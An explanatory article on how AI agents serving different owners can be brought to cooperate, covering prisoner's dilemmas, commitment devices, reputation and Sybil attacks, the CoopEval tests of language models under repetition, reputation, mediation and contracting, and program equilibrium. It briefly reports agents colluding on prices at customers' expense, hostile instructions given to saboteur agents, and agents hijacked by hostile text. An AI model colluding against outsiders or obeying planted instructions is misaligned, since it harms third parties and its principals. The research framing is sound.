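# Infrastructure for cooperation between AI agents: commitments, norms and reputation

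## Why agents with different owners fail to cooperate, and what infrastructure can change

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents can already buy goods online and negotiate terms, and they increasingly meet agents that serve other principals. Agents with different owners often have no common manager to settle their disputes, as two agents of the same company would, and each may do best for its own principal by cheating the other. Infrastructure for cooperation consists of the rules, protocols and records that change how much agents can gain by cheating, such as contracts, sanctions, payment systems and registers of past conduct.

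Suppose that a haulage firm's agent and a retailer's agent agree to swap data, traffic records for sales forecasts. Both send their files at the same moment, and neither can check what it has received until its own file has gone. The other side's data are worth 2 to each firm, and keeping its own data out of a stranger's hands is worth 1. Each agent can send the real file (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect). The result is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of parties who would gain from cooperating and have reason to cheat. The haulier's payoff comes first in each cell:

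| | Retailer's agent cooperates | Retailer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Haulier's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the retailer's agent sends the real file, the haulier's agent gets 2 for being honest and 3 for cheating. If the retailer's agent cheats, the haulier's agent gets 0 for being honest and 1 for cheating. Cheating gets it 1 more in both cases, so uncertainty about the retailer's agent doesn't change its best choice. If it puts the chance of honest treatment at p, it expects 2p from being honest and 2p + 1 from cheating. The retailer's agent has the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had been honest.

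Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its strategy alone. If only one agent became honest, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 3 by defecting. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated. Larger groups face social dilemmas too, for instance when many agents share an online service that slows down if each sends requests without restraint.

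### A problem of commitment

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the players of this game already have complete information, so better understanding or communication cannot help them. Each agent would still do best to cheat, however many assurances the two exchanged. They lack a way to make promises that the other side has reason to believe.

Suppose the haulier's agent binds itself to send the real file if and only if the retailer's agent does so. The retailer's agent then gets 2 if it is honest and 1 if it cheats, so it chooses honesty. The haulier gains from the commitment too, since it gets 2 instead of 1. The commitment must be conditional, because if the haulier's agent bound itself to be honest whatever happened, the retailer's agent would get 2 for honesty and 3 for cheating, and it would cheat.

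A commitment device binds an agent to a future action, or leaves it worse off if it breaks its promise, in a way others can check. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices, which remove an option, from "soft" ones, which change its payoff. In the data swap, a program that holds both files and releases them only when both have passed inspection is a hard device. With a fine of f, which is a soft device, a cheat receives 3 − f against an honest partner and 1 − f against another cheat. If f is greater than 1, both amounts are less than an honest agent would receive against the same partner.

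Conditional promises are difficult for one party to construct alone, because they bind it to a whole pattern of behaviour. Most of those in use are probably contracts, which need every party's consent. Dafoe and colleagues give one exception, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which separate conditional pledges have the effect of a joint agreement. Each participating American state pledges to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states pledge the same.

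### Changing the agents or changing the interaction

To help the data swap succeed, one can change the agents or the terms of the swap. Developers change agents by training them, prompting them and filtering their training data. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call these system-level interventions and compare them to driver training. Traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road instead, and they work even on poorly trained drivers. Similarly, a cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules or information of an interaction that makes cooperation stable without changing what the agents want.

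Training alone would be enough if one organisation controlled every agent. In an open network no organisation does, and many users may modify their agents or run them on their own machines, where no intermediary can monitor them. An agent trained to cooperate unconditionally also gets its principal the 0 in the table whenever it meets a cheat, and principals who keep getting 0 will presumably look for a less scrupulous agent. Hostile text can manipulate even well-behaved agents, and developers have found this weakness difficult to remove.

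Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its principal intends, does not remove the dilemma either. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between several principals whose interests all count. The payoffs in the table belong to the two firms, so an agent perfectly faithful to a firm that cares only about its own payoff will send the worthless file.

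Training still matters. Language models may not play as the table predicts, and only experiments can show how often they defect. They also have to understand a contract or a sanction before it can influence them.

Attempts to govern agents from outside predate language models. In the 1990s researchers on multi-agent systems designed common languages for software agents, among them KQML, in which every message declared the sender's intent, and FIPA-ACL, a standard with 22 kinds of communicative act. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that the standard defined these acts by the sender's private beliefs, so no third party could test whether an agent complied. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. "Commitment machines" then specified a protocol by the promises outstanding at each moment instead of a fixed order of messages, and "electronic institutions"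 enforced roles and norms through software that stood between the agents. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, a preprint that recounts this history to position its own proposal, judges that the agents of that generation could negotiate for their users but kept no durable record of what they had promised. Machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, concentrated on contests such as chess and Go. In a paper calling for the study of situations in which both sides can gain, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning papers went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

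### Agent infrastructure and its three functions

Chan and colleagues applied the outside approach to agents that run on language models. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. The definition excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as memory or rented computing power. They model it on the internet, where HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, enabled online commerce by making it safe to send payments. They sort the infrastructure into three groups by function.

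Attribution ties actions and properties to particular agents and to the people behind them. Identity binding means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or to what it does. The identity need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and disclose it for a legal claim, much as internet providers share information about subscribers in criminal investigations. A certificate is a claim about an agent that others can verify, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies a single running instance, since two copies of one model may serve different users and behave differently. Certification can be unreliable. The company TrustARC certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

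Another group of tools shapes the interaction as it happens. Separate channels for agent traffic would let a service block agents in an emergency without blocking people. Oversight layers let a person or a trusted program stop an action before it takes effect. Communication protocols let agents negotiate and warn each other. Chan and colleagues also include commitment devices in this group.

The remaining function is to detect and remedy harm, through incident reports and rollbacks, which void or undo an action. Rollbacks can also support cooperation. For example, two users could let their agents trade on the understanding that the deal will be reversed if an independent party finds that one agent had hijacked the other. The drawback is moral hazard, because people supervise their agents less carefully when someone else bears the consequences of mistakes.

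These tools differ in how much they depend on other people's choices. A firm benefits from installing an oversight layer even if no other firm has one, but an agent ID is useless until the other side recognises it. Wide adoption also risks locking users into a bad standard. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send internet traffic, but the protocol does not verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, the move to a verifiable version has been slow. Chan and colleagues base their argument on such analogies, not on trials with agents, and they present infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms rather than a complete solution. For instance, binding an agent to a company does not settle how much of the damage the company must pay for.

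### Commitment devices for agents

Chan and colleagues base their account of commitment devices on tools that people already use: legal contracts, escrow and assurance contracts. In escrow, a third party or a program holds money or assets until agreed conditions are met. In an assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter campaign, each pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge as well. Agents with money to spend could use assurance contracts to fund things that benefit many but that no single party would pay for. More ambitiously, future agents that develop AI systems or run AI companies could make a conditional promise like the haulier's, committing not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others make the same commitment.

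Many human commitment devices rely on courts or reputation, and it is unclear how reliably a language model responds to either. Chan and colleagues therefore expect more in the short term from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. One agent writes a program that will transfer a sum when certain conditions hold and deploys it on the blockchain. The other agent reads the program to verify what it will do. Two people could use the same program, so agents don't need a special version of the technology.

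The main limit of a smart contract is that a blockchain holds only what somebody has recorded on it. An agreement about the state of a building therefore depends on a reliable digital report of that state. In the data swap, a program can confirm that a file has arrived, but checking whether the traffic records are genuine requires another test. Other commitment devices are easy to evade. For example, a user who modifies a model to make an agent's promise binding can still switch the agent off. An agent that misreads its principal's wishes may also commit money to something the principal never wanted, and a firmer device makes that error harder to repair.

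Commitment devices help agents that make threats as well as those that make promises. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that devices requiring every party's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than devices one party can use alone. Chan and colleagues leave several questions open, including when the law should enforce commitments between agents, whether private companies will supply enough commitment devices, and which devices would still be needed if agents responded to legal incentives as people do.

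### What makes a promise hold

Formal devices cover only part of what agents do to one another, and norms and reputation govern much of the rest. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and enforce. They enforce it with sanctions, which are costs they impose on an agent for breaking a norm or an agreement. A reputation system is a record of an agent's past conduct that future partners can consult. Dafoe and colleagues describe a reputation as collateral, an asset that its owner stands to lose by cheating.

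All these arrangements need a party whom others can identify, conduct that they can observe, and a consequence that reaches the party responsible. The fine in the data swap depends on all three. If a cheat pays the fine f only with probability q, the expected fine is q × f, which must exceed 1 to deter cheating. If the retailer can trace and prove one fraud in four, the fine must be above 4, but if it can trace none, no fine is large enough.

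With reputation, the penalty for cheating is lost future business rather than a fine. Suppose that agents play the dilemma repeatedly, that after each round there is a probability d of another, and that everyone refuses to cooperate with an agent that has ever cheated. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 a round, for a total of 2/(1 − d) on average. An agent that cheats earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating earns at least as much as cheating when d is at least one half. If agents share a record of who has cheated, partners who have never met a cheater can also refuse to cooperate with it.

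Now suppose the cheat can discard its name and register a new one for free. The record is still accurate and everybody can see it, but it describes a name that nobody uses any more. If partners trust newcomers, the cheat earns 3 in every round instead of only in the first. Its total is 3/(1 − d), which is more than honesty brings for any value of d.

Economists noticed the problem when people began trading online under invented names. Friedman and Resnick (1998), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record. They proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population of players who meet at random and occasionally make mistakes. But honest newcomers are treated poorly too. An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers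 from the start, but it would exclude those with little to gain. The problem is likely to be worse for agents than for people because, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) observes, software can automate the creation of identities.

A dishonest party can also use many false identities at once to gain influence or escape punishment, which is called a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues mention a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and streaming it from multiple fake accounts. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on computer networks without a central operator. Douceur argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

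A network can make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing, but a party with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten newcomers. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the same machine can return under new names without limit. Letting established members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because if admission takes q vouchers, q conspirators can admit as many invented members as they like. Douceur proved these limits and concluded that such defences work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and the whole system tests everyone at the same time, which no large network can arrange. Agents already face this threat. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, cites measurements in which manipulating scores in public agent registries cost very little.

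These results again raise the problem of attribution. An agent is a process that its owner can delete and restart, so a penalty has to fall on someone who persists. Liu therefore argues that every chain of responsibility should end at a person or company that the law can reach. But Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger personal safety and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents.

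### Cooperative is not the same as prosocial

The data swap, as described, affects only the two firms, but the same payoffs can arise when cooperation harms other people. For example, two shops might let agents set their prices. Cooperating means keeping to an agreed high price, and defecting means undercutting it. Each shop earns 2 if both hold the price, 1 if both undercut, and 3 if it undercuts alone. A fine above 1 stabilises cooperation as it did before, but now customers pay the higher price. An outcome is prosocial if it is good for those affected by an interaction, including people who take no part in it. The price agreement is therefore cooperative but not prosocial. It is collusion, which is cooperation among agents that benefits them at the expense of outsiders.

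Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the danger but still propose, as a baseline hypothesis, that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to leave people better off overall. One of their arguments is that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. In the example of the shops, the harm may not be second-order, since the customers may well lose more than the two owners gain. Dafoe and colleagues grant that the strength of the argument depends on the social context and on the kind of cooperation that improves.

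## CoopEval: four mechanisms tested on the same games

Game theory can show that selfish players have reason to cooperate under certain rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models act on that reason. It put six models through the same games under four cooperation mechanisms (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting) and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Each mechanism can in theory sustain full cooperation, but the models achieved 80 per cent of the possible gains under contracting and only 23 per cent under one of the two reputation systems.

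### The games and the players

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning before answering. Each model played against every other model and copies of itself. Each was instructed to maximise its own points, and the moves were labelled A0 and A1 so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence its choice. The model gave a probability for each move, and a program used those probabilities to pick one at random, because language models are poor at acting randomly.

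One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the data swap. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Both would do well at 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads them down to 2.

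In the public goods game, three players each hold 1 point and may put it into a common pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributed point returns only 0.5 to its contributor, so selfish players keep their points and end with 1 each, although they would each have 1.5 if all contributed. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while the owner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the owner shares, and both get 4 if neither does. The owner always earns more by keeping the proceeds, so an investor who foresees this does not invest.

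A fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check and did not count towards the averages. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in this game, and the players only have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

To compare games with different stakes, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. In the data swap, each honest choice adds 1 to the joint total, so the average score in a single round equals the share of honest choices.

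With no mechanism, the average was 0.072. The newer models defected almost every time in all four dilemmas. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it did so about one time in five. Earlier studies had linked free-riding to reasoning models, but here the newer models without reasoning did the same.

### Repetition

Under repetition, the same agents play many rounds and see each other's earlier moves. This allows direct reciprocity, in which an agent treats its partner as that partner has treated it. In the tournaments Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs around 1980, a strategy called tit for tat did particularly well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

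A player using a harsher strategy, the grim trigger, cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Defecting against this player gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so it brings no expected net gain if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. The chance given in the prompts was 0.8, so there would be four later rounds on average, for an expected loss of 4.

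The punishment must also be worth carrying out. It is in this case, because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that never occur when everyone follows them.

This works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, they would defect in that round because no punishment could follow, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models saw only the three most recent rounds, but that is enough to deter defection. Even if retaliation lasted just three rounds, a player who defected would gain 1 and lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

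### Reputation

Under the reputation mechanism, each agent gets a new, randomly chosen partner every round and sees what that partner did before. The mechanism relies on indirect reciprocity, in which agents cooperate with those who have cooperated with others. If strangers punish a cheater as reliably as its victim would, the calculation is the same as for repetition.

Strangers, however, have more trouble judging an agent by its record. If the record shows that the retailer's agent sent someone a worthless file last week, the agent may have been cheating an honest partner or punishing a known cheat. If later partners treat both cases alike, punishing a cheat damages an agent's own reputation, so agents have a reason not to do it.

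A rule called standing solves the problem. Every agent starts with the label "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects against a good partner, while defecting against a bad partner leaves its label unchanged. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know how its partner's earlier partners behaved, how their partners behaved, and so on.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions. In Reputation−, agents saw only their partner's recent games. In Reputation+, they also saw the histories of the partner's former partners and of the agents those partners had met. Every agent kept the same number throughout, so none could escape its record by changing identity.

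### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who asks it to. Players can still move for themselves, and they know the mediator's full plan in advance. Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed the idea in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). In CoopEval, the plan depended only on how many players delegated, and the mediator made the same move for everyone who did.

For the data swap, a good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating becomes a third option, and the haulier's payoffs are as follows:

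| | Retailer's agent cooperates | Retailer's agent defects | Retailer's agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier's agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Haulier's agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Haulier's agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the retailer's agent also delegates. The haulier risks nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated then too, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a defecting agent could exploit it just as easily.

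### Contracting

A contract in CoopEval is a set of payments between the players that depend on their moves. It shifts points from one player to another and creates none. Suppose that a lone defector must pay t to the partner it cheated. If the retailer's agent cooperates, the haulier's agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − t for defecting. If the retailer's agent defects, the haulier's agent gets t for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is the better reply in both cases when t is greater than 1. With t = 2 the game becomes:

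| | Retailer's agent cooperates | Retailer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Haulier's agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Unlike a fine, the transfer compensates the victim, so an agent can safely be honest even with a partner it expects to cheat.

The models wrote contracts by attaching a payment to each move. For example, a contract might have each player receive 1 point from the other for cooperating and pay the other 1 point for defecting. The payments cancel out if both players make the same move, and a lone defector pays a total of 2 points. The contract takes effect only if everybody signs. Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that payments each player can promise alone do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

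### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem (Theorem 1) that covers all these mechanisms. It applies to any game in which the players move once and simultaneously, and some combination of moves would give every player more than they get in an equilibrium. In the data swap, for example, mutual defection is the equilibrium, but both players would get more from mutual honesty. In any such game, the players can obtain the higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracting, and also under repetition or Reputation+ if another round is likely enough.

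The proof adapts the grim trigger to each mechanism. The players follow a path that leads to the better outcome, and they return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. With reputation, the standing rule's labels determine whom to punish. With mediation, the path also covers the earlier stage in which players propose mediators and vote on them. Everyone proposes the mediator that cooperates only if all delegate, approves no other, and delegates to it if it wins. If a different mediator wins, everyone ignores it and defects, so a player gains nothing by proposing or approving another one. The argument for contracts is the same, with payments large enough to make the desired move the best one whatever the others do.

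Game theorists already knew these arguments for the separate mechanisms, and the theorem puts them in a common form. Other familiar aids fail the test because defecting still gives a player a higher payoff if the players only talk beforehand, if one of them publicly commits to a move, or if a third party only recommends moves.

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out bad ones. An agent whose partner will defect in every round can do no better than defect. An agent whose partner rejects every contract or ignores every mediator can't get a payoff above 1 either. Universal defection is therefore still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

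The guarantee is also weaker for Reputation− and for all versions in the experiment that show only a limited history. For these, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be an ordinary equilibrium, in which players might not find it worthwhile to carry out the threatened punishments.

### Results in a mixed population

The scores below are averages over all pairings or groups of the six models. The figures for single games are the published average payoffs, converted to the 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the score after selection for higher payoffs.

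| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Mean of the four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not computed |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
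| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

All the mechanisms raised the average, but the ranking of the top ones depended on the game. Repetition, mediation and contracting scored close together in the prisoner's dilemma, while repetition came first in the trust game. Nearly all of contracting's overall lead over mediation came from the public goods game. Without that game, contracting would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

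Mediation probably did worse there because one player who doesn't delegate can undo it for all three. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and about seven in ten groups of three included at least one of them. GPT-4o sometimes wrote in its reasoning that delegating was the best move, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

The averages also do not show who gained. In the trust game, the two players together receive 20 whenever the investor pays in, even if the owner keeps everything, so a high average does not mean that owners shared. Under contracts, the two Gemini versions scored 1.06 and 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. In the public goods game, it ended with 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed,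 though its results varied widely between runs.

### Selection for higher payoffs

Principals can switch agents and will tend to choose those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. They started with the six models in equal shares and let models with higher payoffs take a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps.

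Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the average rose to almost 1. Selection can't be applied to reputation, because partners change every round and there is no fixed payoff for one model against another.

Some models that did well at first did worse as the population changed. In the public goods game under contracts, Qwen3-30B was the second most successful model at the start and the second least successful at the end. Repetition, mediation and contracting performed almost equally after selection, so their original ranking seems to reflect mainly how well each works when some players are weak or erratic.

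This is encouraging evidence for the outside approach to cooperation, since the same selection pressure that removes cooperative agents from the bare game favors them once a mechanism is in place. But the test included only six existing models, none of them trained specifically to exploit a mediator or a contract, so it cannot show that such an agent would lose.

### Proposals and votes

Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and all players marked the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Under contracting, the players then decided whether to sign the winning contract.

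Most of the proposed mediators and contracts were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games, largely because of poor designs by GPT-4o and by Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts working 83 per cent of the time and those of the other models between 50 and 67 per cent.

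The vote limits the damage from a bad proposal, because one good proposal is enough if the players recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often.

Voting probably also helped by giving agents a common plan before they moved. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so agents need a reason to expect the others to aim for the better one. Repetition and reputation had no voting stage, so the experiment compares two mechanisms that include a procedure for reaching agreement, mediation and contracting, with two that do not.

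### The models' reasons, and the failure of reputation

GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players, read the reasoning behind each decision and marked which of 15 kinds of justification it contained. This analysis excluded the version of Gemini without reasoning. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. Competitiveness and dislike of inequality were rare.

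A model's written reason does not prove what caused its move, and having another model interpret that reason adds a second source of error. Here the behaviour supports the stated reasons. The same models almost always defected in the games without a mechanism, so a general inclination to be kind cannot explain why they cooperated under contracts.

The models reasoned differently under the reputation mechanism. They expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of cases, far more than under any other mechanism, and did not appeal to reciprocity. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

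Many records were bad from the start because, in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis defected or undercut their partners between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Later partners punished them by defecting, which added defections to the punishers' own records. Reputation+ gave the models the information they needed to tell punishment from cheating, but they cooperated even less with it.

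Changes to the settings also had effects that the theory does not predict. A higher chance of another round should strengthen the incentive to cooperate, but when Tewolde and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff under Reputation− fell from 1.54 to 1.32. Such changes had little effect under Repetition.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an essay on the research programme, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation system, the agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and choose a response.

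The explanation fits the uncertainty in the models' reasoning, but nobody has measured legibility separately from success. The evidence that extra information does harm is also mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Reputation+ did slightly better than Reputation− when the models saw two rounds of history instead of three, and also when the chance of another round was 0.9.

### How far to trust the ranking

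Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. They accept that this may be too few to establish a result for any single combination and rely on the averages instead. More runs would make the averages steadier, but with only four games, a single game can still decide how the mechanisms rank, as the public goods game did for contracting and mediation.

The experiment tested one version each of repetition, mediation and contracting, and two of reputation. Tewolde acknowledges that the proposals and votes may explain some of the success of mediation and contracting. He also says the reputation systems may have failed partly because agents could not agree on a norm for reading the records. A system that labelled each agent good or bad might do better. He presents the ranking as a starting point for comparing more versions of each mechanism.

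By design, every mechanism also worked perfectly in the games. Payments always arrived, mediators kept to their plans, records were accurate and no agent could change its name. Outside a game, a contract about the quality of traffic records is only as reliable as the test of those records, and a mediator needs the trust of both firms. Repetition needs neither a test nor a trusted mediator, a considerable advantage that the scores do not measure. Tewolde accepts that there may be no best mechanism for every setting and proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" listing each mechanism's requirements and known failures.

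### Later tests

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that learn how similar they are, repeated the bare prisoner's dilemma with nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All except GPT-4o again defected essentially every time, so the need for some mechanism does not seem to be limited to the original six models. But the study did not rerun the four mechanisms, so it does not show whether their ranking would hold for newer models.

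Other work supports some of these findings. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language-model agents cooperated more with contracts than with ordinary trading in a bargaining board game, though precise contracts may work less well when events are hard to foresee. *SODE* (2026), which tests models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, is less favourable to repetition. It found that models trained to follow instructions can keep cooperating when others exploit them, and that reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains.

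The most direct challenge comes from *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), which used a richer setting. It simulated a market with 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and needed the other two, which it got by bartering with a fixed set of neighbours. It could also take a neighbour's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

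Mediation came first, with a cumulative average of 1,556 points for the honest agents. Agents that could only talk to each other reached 1,209. Contracting (1,130) and a public reputation score (1,105) both did worse than talk alone.

Contracts in the market took several steps to propose, sign and carry out, and agents let many lapse. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, other agents rejected 723 and left 725 unanswered. The parties breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due, although each breach carried a penalty worth twice the benefit of one unit of goods. There were only 2,717 trades under contracting, compared with 12,563 when agents could only talk. An honest agent gained little from a contract with a partner that would have delivered anyway.

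Even with talk alone, the agents in the market met the same neighbours repeatedly and kept a record of how each had behaved, so they already had most of what CoopEval calls repetition. Contracting and reputation were therefore compared with a baseline of repeated meetings, whereas the baseline in CoopEval's bare games is a single meeting between strangers.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and their own figures suggest that chance may have strongly affected the results. To test mediation, they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and gave them six successive versions of hostile instructions. The last version reduced the honest agents' total by 13.3 per cent, which they take as evidence that mediation weakens under attack but does not fail. However, the first version raised the total by 14 per cent. They attribute the rise to extra trade from the inept saboteurs,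 but with one run each, it could also be ordinary variation. If variation is that large, the market study cannot establish that contracting or reputation is worse than talk, since they trailed it by only 7 and 9 per cent. Mediation's lead of 29 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, and mediation is the only one of the four mechanisms that did well in both studies.

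## Commitment by showing one's program

A mediator or a contract needs a third party that both firms trust. An agent can also make a believable promise by publishing the program that will choose its move. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each party submits a program, a computer runs them all, and each program can read the others' text before it chooses. He built on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The programs form a program equilibrium if no party would gain by changing its program while the others keep theirs.

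If both agents in the data swap promise to send the real file only if the other does, their promises are circular. Tennenholtz avoided this by making the promise depend on the text of the other agent's program. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both firms submit this program, the texts match and each firm gets 2. If the retailer submits anything else, the texts differ, so the haulier's program defects and the retailer gets at most 1, whatever its new program does. The same is true for the haulier, so neither firm gains by submitting a different program. The firms play only once and need no fine or record of past conduct. As with the mechanisms in CoopEval, mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

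### Repairing exact matching

The program compares characters and ignores behaviour, a problem Caspar Oesterheld explained in an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Both programs defect if either text has an extra space or states the same rule in another order, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Firms can agree on a text beforehand, but their programs are unlikely to match if they write them independently.

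Looser text checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway.

A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent will do. LaVictoire and five co-authors developed programs that do this using mathematical proof, in work that came out of a 2013 workshop. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program.

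Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both copies cooperate" is provable, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. The copies then find that proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works when the search for a proof is limited, provided that the limit is high enough.

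What a program does when it finds no proof affects its payoff. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect loses to one that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. In the data swap, the first program would get 0 and the second 3.

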